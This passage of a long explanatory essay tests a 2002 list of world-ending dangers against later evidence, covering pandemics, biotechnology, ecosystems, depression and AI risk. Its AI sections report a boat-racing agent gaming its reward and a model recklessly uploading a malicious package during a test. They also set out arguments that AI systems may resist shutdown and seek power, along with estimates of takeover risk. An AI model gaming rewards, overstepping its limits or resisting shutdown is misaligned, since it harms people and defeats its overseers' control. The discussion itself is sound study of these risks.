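His other remedy was to rebuild public health services, which had struggled with the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. Congress funded this at first, but the main federal grant that helps states prepare for health emergencies fell from about 940 million dollars in 2002 to 675 million by 2020, or about half its original value after inflation. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index still ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness, but more than 1.2 million Americans then died of COVID-19. The most effective response was new vaccines, developed quickly, which Petranek hadn't mentioned. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines had prevented nearly 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year.

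Governments adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but it is not yet in force. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that countries still disagree about an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and its genetic sequence, and in return would get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. African governments want companies to sign contracts before they see the material, because they fear giving it away and then having to wait behind other countries for vaccines. Some negotiators reply that companies can often get the sequences elsewhere. The deadline for the annex is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United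 States left WHO in January 2026.

### Biotechnology

Petranek based his warning about biotechnology on two incidents involving Bt maize, which carries a bacterial gene for a protein that kills certain insects. The first involved StarLink, a variety that American regulators had approved only for animal feed because its protein was slow to digest and might cause allergies. In September 2000 it was found in taco shells. The CDC tested blood from people who believed it had made them ill and found no sign of an allergy to the protein. Petranek was right that somebody should have foreseen the mix-up, since farmers and grain merchants use the same equipment to handle maize for food and for feed. The Environmental Protection Agency later stopped approving crops only for animal feed.

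For the second incident, he relied on a November 2001 *Nature* paper by David Quist and Ignacio Chapela. They tested traditional maize from the mountains of Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, and found a stretch of DNA that engineers commonly use to switch on added genes. They also reported that the foreign DNA had scattered through the maize genome. Critics replied that the scattering was an artefact of the laboratory method, and in April 2002 *Nature* said the evidence had not been strong enough to justify publication.

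Later surveys disagreed. Sol Ortiz-García and colleagues tested more than 150,000 seeds collected in Oaxaca in 2003 and 2004 and found no modified genes. In 2009 Alma Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues found them in 3 of 23 places sampled in 2001. The most likely explanation is that the genes had reached some fields but not most, and that Quist and Chapela were right that the genes were present but wrong about the scattering. The maize was farmers' own varieties, not wild maize as Petranek said. Mexico had banned planting modified maize in 1998, and it added a ban to its constitution in 2025.

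Neither case supports his warning that "superweeds and superpests" could quickly destroy the world's food supply. Such weeds and pests now exist, though mostly because they have evolved resistance to the herbicides and Bt proteins that farmers overused. They cost farmers money, and farmers respond by changing crops or chemicals.

Powell had called the deliberate misuse of biotechnology "scariest of all". Petranek left it out, although he spoke only months after the anthrax letters killed five people. Deliberate attacks matter because an attacker could try to overcome the limits of natural epidemics. Evolution favours germs that spread, which are not necessarily the deadliest. In 2010 Powell wrote that nobody had yet designed a deadly pathogen. The tools have improved greatly since then. In September 2025 Samuel King and colleagues reported working viruses whose entire genomes an AI model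 had designed. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the model's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to their most capable models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

Mirror life comes closest to the world-ending danger in Petranek's title. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and every known organism uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite set. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural predators might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. They estimated that building one was at least a decade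 away and recommended against trying. Whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food outside a laboratory is uncertain, but stopping the research now would be much easier than removing an organism that had escaped.

Petranek wanted biotechnology to receive the same scrutiny as nuclear power plants. In the United States, a single regulator licenses nuclear plants and keeps inspectors on site, while three agencies still share responsibility for biotechnology, the arrangement he complained about after StarLink. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous listed germs face registration, background checks and inspections. Controls are weaker for companies that make DNA to order. The American rules of 2024 on checking orders and customers applied through conditions on federal research grants, so they did not bind every seller. The gap between nuclear and biological oversight is wider internationally,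 because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites around the world but the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors. In July 2001, seven months before the talk, the United States rejected a plan to add inspections.

### Ecosystems

The "screed" by 19 oceanographers that Petranek described was *Historical Overfishing and the Recent Collapse of Coastal Ecosystems*, a research paper published in *Science* in July 2001. Jeremy Jackson wrote it with 18 colleagues, including archaeologists and palaeontologists. They combined evidence from sediments, old bones and historical records to work out what coasts were like before people fished them heavily. In the cases they studied, overfishing came before pollution and other human damage, often by centuries.

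They also explained why the damage took so long to show. In the Caribbean, fish that ate seaweed kept it from smothering the coral. After people caught most of these fish, sea urchins ate the seaweed and the reefs still looked healthy. When a disease killed the urchins in the 1980s, seaweed took over. This supports Petranek's point that scientists often discover trouble late, though the paper was about coasts and did not say the oceans as a whole were near collapse.

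Petranek said that extinctions were running at 10,000 times the rate in the fossil record. Powell had given the same number, but only "by some estimates". In 2014 Stuart Pimm and colleagues put the figure at about 1,000 times, using a natural rate of one extinction a year for every ten million species. At that natural rate, the world's 6,000 or so mammal species would lose one about every 1,700 years, and at 10,000 times that rate they would lose 600 a century. Zoologists have recorded fewer than 100 mammal extinctions since 1500. Insects and other little-studied groups may be losing species that nobody has named, but Petranek's figure doesn't fit the record for mammals, which are among the best-known animals. Kristen Saban and John Wiens found in 2025 that recorded extinctions in many groups had peaked about a century ago, and that a large share were on islands. Many surviving species are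 still declining, so a slower extinction rate doesn't mean that nature is recovering.

Petranek used the "marginal tree" in the Amazon to illustrate a tipping point, where cutting down one more tree makes the whole forest collapse. The mechanism behind this is real, because trees draw water from the soil and release it as vapour, which falls again as rain farther west. Clearing the forest therefore dries out the trees downwind and makes them more likely to burn. Thomas Lovejoy and Carlos Nobre suggested in 2018 that much of the forest could turn into savanna once people had cleared 20 to 25 per cent of it. People have cleared roughly a sixth so far.

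A single threshold for the whole Amazon is probably too simple, since some regions could be lost while others survive. Bernardo Flores and colleagues estimated in 2024 that by 2050 between 10 and 47 per cent of the Amazon's forests will face combinations of heat, drought, fire and clearing that could push them into a different state. Global warming, which Petranek left off his list, is a large part of the danger. He also said that the forest could take the atmosphere with it. Losing the Amazon would not leave people short of oxygen, because it uses nearly as much as it makes, but its trees and soils hold as much carbon as the world emits in 15 to 20 years.

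Nobody adopted Petranek's proposed twenty-year halt to logging, and most forest loss comes instead from clearing land for cattle and crops. Brazil cleared about 27,800 square kilometres of Amazon forest in 2004 and about 5,800 in the year to July 2025. Clearing fell and then more than doubled between those years, so the lower rate depends on who governs Brazil.

Petranek's success story was a no-fishing zone with a 200-mile radius at "Georges Bank, or the Grand Banks", where he said almost all the fish had come back. These are two different places. On Georges Bank, off New England, the United States closed about 17,000 square kilometres in 1994 to the gear that catches cod, haddock and flounder, though some other fishing continued. The results varied by species:

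| Species on Georges Bank | What happened after the closures |
|---|---|
| Sea scallops | By 1998, scallops large enough to harvest were 14 times as dense inside the closed areas as outside |
| Haddock | Recovered strongly in the 2000s, then fell back from their peak |
| Yellowtail flounder | Increased at first, then collapsed |
| Cod | Never recovered |

Cod on the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, were still close to their lowest recorded numbers when Petranek spoke. Canada had closed the main cod fishery there in 1992 and did not reopen it commercially until 2024, with a small quota. Closures work best for animals that stay put, such as scallops. Cod also suffered from warming water and continued fishing outside the closed areas. Governments have since taken up the broader idea of protected areas. In 2022 they set a target of protecting 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030, and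 a treaty allowing reserves on the high seas took effect in January 2026.

### The loss of the will to survive

Petranek said the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that one person in five was clinically depressed, which would have been more than 1.2 billion people. In its October 2001 report, the WHO put the number with depression at 121 million. Powell had quoted the WHO's figure of 500 million people with any psychological disorder, about one in twelve. The WHO now estimates that about 332 million people have depression, or 4 per cent of the population. Part of the increase since 2001 comes from better surveys and a larger population.

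He also said that life expectancy was rising by almost a year every year. Worldwide, it rose from about 66.8 years in 2000 to 73.1 in 2019, or by four months a year. COVID-19 then reversed nearly a decade of progress, and life expectancy in 2023 was still slightly below its 2019 level, according to WHO. American life expectancy rose by only about two years between 2000 and 2024. Petranek expected that people would soon think of 100 as a normal lifespan, but Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued in 2024 that no more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach that age unless medicine can slow ageing.

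Longer lives have not led to more suicides overall, though Petranek feared they would make people despair. Older people have the highest suicide rates in most of the world, as he said, but the global rate fell by about a third between 2000 and 2019. About 727,000 people killed themselves in 2021, while about 130 million babies were born.

Those numbers also show why depression can't plausibly end humanity. It causes enormous suffering, breaks up families and keeps people from working, but most people don't have it at any given time, and many who do recover. An illness can cause extinction only if it kills nearly everyone or stops them having children, and depression does neither. When Powell returned to the subject in 2010, he wrote that mass insanity would not destroy the world unless it set off an all-out war or a terrorist attack.

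Petranek said a combination of drugs and talking therapy could cure about 98 per cent of cases of severe depression. The largest American trial, which John Rush and colleagues reported in 2006, gave patients up to four treatments in turn. About a third recovered on the first drug. The researchers calculated that 67 per cent would have recovered after all four if nobody had dropped out. Many patients did drop out, and a reanalysis in 2023 put the figure at 35 per cent, so Petranek's wish for better drugs was reasonable. As he had feared, several large companies cut back their psychiatric research around 2010, but American regulators approved a fast-acting nasal spray, esketamine, in 2019.

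His demand for insurance to cover mental illness has fared best. A 1996 law already stopped many employers' health plans from setting lower spending caps for mental illness than for other conditions, but plans could still charge more per visit or cover fewer visits. The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008 ended both practices for most large plans that cover mental health, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most new individual and small-employer plans to cover it from 2014. Congress also phased out a rule that had Medicare, the federal programme for people over 65, pay only half the cost of most outpatient psychiatric care. Finding a therapist who accepts insurance is still difficult. Regulators tightened the parity rules in 2024 partly to address this, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the new requirements.

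## What did Petranek and his magazine say about intelligent machines?

*Discover* put robots on its list in 2000 but treated them as a film cliché. Petranek dropped them from the 2002 talk and, when he brought them back in 2013, introduced them as comic relief. Other writers already took the danger seriously in 2002, and one of them read Petranek's list that same month and thought runaway AI belonged on it.

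### From a yawn to a joke

In item 16 of the 2000 article, Powell summed up the scenario as people building smart robots that turn on them, then added "Yawn." Films and comic books had used the plot for decades, he wrote, and there were still no smart robots. He then turned to believers such as Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics department, who expected machines to match human intelligence by 2040 and then surpass it. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, expected people to download their brains into machines. The item had now shifted from a robot takeover to people choosing to merge with their machines, and Powell left readers to decide whether that would be the end of humanity or its next stage.

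He closed with virtual reality, which journalists around 1989 had feared would permanently absorb people. Using it turned out to be like playing Pac-Man with a bowling ball taped to your head. The example is a fair warning about hype but weak evidence about AI, because clumsy early products show only that a technology is new.

Petranek left robots out in 2002 without giving a reason. When Powell updated the list in 2010, he put a robot takeover in the "indeterminate" group, along with alien invasion and divine intervention, because the technology had made "only modest progress since 2000". Yet he also added the "singularity", when human and machine intelligence would become indistinguishable, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected in 2045, and rated it "indeterminate, but likely". The two ratings are hard to reconcile, since both scenarios require machines about as intelligent as people.

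"Modest progress" was a reasonable description in 2010 but was soon out of date. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet got about 15 per cent of the pictures wrong in a standard image-recognition contest, while the runner-up got 26 per cent wrong. Today's AI systems developed from that approach.

In his TEDx talk a year later, Petranek introduced robots with "Now, for a little humor" and spent fewer than 100 words on them. He said computers would be smarter than people in 20years. As evidence, he cited Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and Google's self-driving car. Each could do only one job, so Deep Blue, for example, couldn't have played draughts.

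Petranek's remedy was to become a cyborg. The audience laughed, but Minsky and Kurzweil had seriously proposed more or less the same thing. An implant might give someone faster access to a machine, but it wouldn't make the machine's goals match that person's, and the machine's goals would matter more as it did more of the thinking. Petranek wanted a new federal agency for synthetic life, one place lower on the same list, but he proposed no government action on machines smarter than people.

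Petranek left machines out again when he turned to Mars. In *Your kids might live on Mars. Here's how they'll survive* (2015), a TED talk, he recalled the 2002 list but named only the asteroid from it. In *It's Time for Us to Become a Spacefaring Species*, an interview about his Mars book, he gave an asteroid and the dying Sun as ways humanity could go extinct. He told the TED audience that once people live on other planets, "humans will survive no matter what happens on Earth." A hostile or indifferent superintelligence is an exception, because it could also build rockets and reach those planets.

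### The warnings available in 2002

Six months before *Discover* published its list, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published a long, worried essay in *Wired* called *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He traced his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, an inventor he respected, told him that they were coming soon.

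Joy read Moravec very differently from Powell. Powell reported that Moravec foresaw a "symbiotic relationship" between people and machines. Joy quoted a passage from Moravec's book *Robot* in which competing robot industries drive up the price of matter, energy and space until human beings can't afford to stay alive. Moravec compared them to the marsupials of South America, which mostly died out within a few thousand years of meeting slightly more efficient mammals from the north. (He also thought that governments could tax the robots and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while, so Powell's cheerful version had some basis.)

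The essay also describes a disaster that doesn't require competition. Joy found it in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, quoted in Kurzweil's book, and was disturbed to see some merit in it. In this scenario, people hand decisions to machines because the machines make better ones. Eventually the systems that keep society running become too complicated for anyone to manage without the machines, and switching them off would amount to suicide. The machines are then in control, even though nobody surrendered and no robot rebelled.

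Joy's own argument was that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might all copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building them would take knowledge rather than rare materials or large facilities, so a small group could do it. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

The weak point was Joy's timetable. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as a personal computer of 2000, and thought that an intelligent robot might then be possible. The hardware arrived early. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 performs about a thousand trillion low-precision operations a second, roughly a million times what a good home computer managed in 2000. But Joy did not explain how faster computers would become intelligent, and he admitted that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine when he worked on software or chips.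 *Discover* knew of his fears. Powell cited him in the item on nanotechnology, but only for the idea that tiny machines would make good weapons.

On 25 February 2002 someone using Hal Finney's address posted Petranek's ten dangers to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who expected technology to transform human life. Finney was a programmer who later received the first Bitcoin payment. The post, *Top 10 ways the world will end* (2002), rejected most of the list. It argued that depression could not end the species because people who weren't depressed would have more children, and that aliens were unlikely to turn up just as humans were about to transform themselves. It also argued that records of past asteroids, magnetic reversals and extreme solar flares showed they were too rare to threaten everyone in the next few centuries.

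That left epidemics, biotechnology and ecosystem collapse. Finney added nanotechnology and "runaway AI", which together with biotechnology made up what he called Joy's unholy trinity. He thought that if humanity were gone in a century, one of these five would probably be the cause, but he didn't know how to rank them. His method was better than *Discover*'s because he separated the dangers with a known frequency from those without one, and noticed that the known frequencies were reassuringly low.

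Seven hours later Brian Atkins (2002) of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence replied and recommended a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which was already on the web and appeared in a journal the following month. The institute was a small organisation founded in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI, though managing the risks later became its main purpose.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the subject its name. He argued that humanity can't learn to handle such risks by trial and error, because it wouldn't recover from the first error. He listed the ways humanity might end suddenly, roughly in order of how likely he thought they were. Misused nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, ahead of engineered germs, and asteroids were near the bottom. Petranek had put asteroids first and left out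 Bostrom's top four.

### Harm without malice

Powell's robots "turn against us", as do the robots in the films he was tired of. The superintelligence in Bostrom's example instead does what it is told. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had given a version of this warning in 1960, when he wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

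The alignment problem starts with the difficulty of stating a purpose. Engineers can't write down everything they care about, so they train a system on a measure that usually goes along with it. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it rammed other boats and repeatedly caught fire, it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

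This is funny in a game, but it becomes frightening when the system is more capable than the people who might correct it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, writing in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), pointed out that nearly any goal is easier to reach for a system that can't be switched off, has copies of itself, and controls more money and computing power. A system could therefore resist its owners and compete with them for resources even if none of the goals it was given involved them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, compares people to ants whose heap is buried under a skyscraper by builders who have nothing against ants.

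A truly intelligent machine would probably understand what people meant, as critics often reply, but it might not want the same thing. Omohundro argues that a rational system's goals are separate from its reasoning. A better objection is that his argument describes an idealised system that relentlessly pursues one goal. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody has shown that training must produce such a system. The computer scientist Cal Newport, whose blog post *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes the ant comparison, accuses Yudkowsky of sloppy thinking and hyperbole. The argument establishes that intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but it doesn't estimate the probability of disaster.

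Small versions of the problem have now happened outside games. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a hacking test. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation, but they had connected it to the real internet by mistake. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Nothing suggests that the model was protecting itself or gathering power, so the case supports only the earlier part of the argument, that a capable system can do harm while trying to do what it was asked.

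### Smarter than us by 2033?

Petranek's 20 years run out in 2033. He didn't say what he meant by "smarter", and the answer in December 2026 depends on it.

If he meant mathematics, machines are progressing faster than he predicted. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. In November, mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

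Models are doing less well at ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. The models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A computer can often check whether a proof is right, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a research report makes the right point, which may partly explain the gap.

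If "smarter" means better at everything, most forecasters think 2033 is too early. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI will outperform top professionals (those at the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, chose 2047. Moravec's 2040 falls between these dates and Petranek's.

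The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics, and such forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress before. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. 2033 is therefore possible, though Epoch's results suggest that a good deal is still missing. It certainly looks more plausible now than the date Petranek took seriously. In 2015 he predicted that people would land on Mars in 2027, but a crew would have to leave around now and nobody is ready to go.

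### Where AI ranks among the dangers

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the "risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) mentions that the signatories included the head of Anthropic, who was building the technology.

The best-known ranking is from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters estimated something narrower, the chance of human extinction by 2100.

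| Danger | Ord, 2020 | Tournament specialists, 2022 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Asteroid or comet | 0.0001% | – | – |

The asteroid figure comes from counting asteroids and past impacts. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes, so forecasters usually divide the scenario into steps, guess a probability for each and multiply them.

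The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this openly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), with 2070 as his deadline:

- 65 per cent that people can build AI capable of planning and acting on its own at a high level
- 80 per cent that they have strong incentives to do so
- 40 per cent that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive
- 65 per cent that some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage
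- 40 per cent that this ends with humanity losing control altogether
- 95 per cent that the result is an existential catastrophe

Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and multiplying them together gives about 5 per cent. Lowering every figure by ten percentage points reduces the result to 1.6 per cent, and raising every figure by ten, up to a maximum of 100, increases it to nearly 13 per cent. Few people could be confident that any one of these guesses is right to within ten points, and Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 per cent.

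The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that AI extinction has neither, so the estimates are just intuitions expressed as numbers. The tournament gives them some support, because specialists and superforecasters argued for months and their estimates for AI still differed by a factor of about eight.

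Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, tried to do without probabilities. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they asked whether AI could kill everyone by starting a nuclear war, releasing engineered germs or filling the air with powerful greenhouse gases. Nuclear war seemed unable to kill everyone. They could not rule out the other two, but thought that both would be extremely hard to carry out and would probably take long enough for people to notice and respond. An AI system would have to aim to cause extinction, control physical equipment, keep running without human maintenance and deceive people along the way. Bostrom would reject the first condition, since his calculator kills everyone as a side effect.

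Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 10 per cent or 0.38 per cent as a measurement. But anyone dividing a budget among dangers, as Petranek wanted to do, has to rank them, and a ranking can be right even when the estimates behind it are far off. Even the superforecasters' figure for AI is 3,800 times Ord's figure for asteroids. To rank asteroids above intelligent machines, as Petranek did, someone would have to be confident that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is below one in a million.
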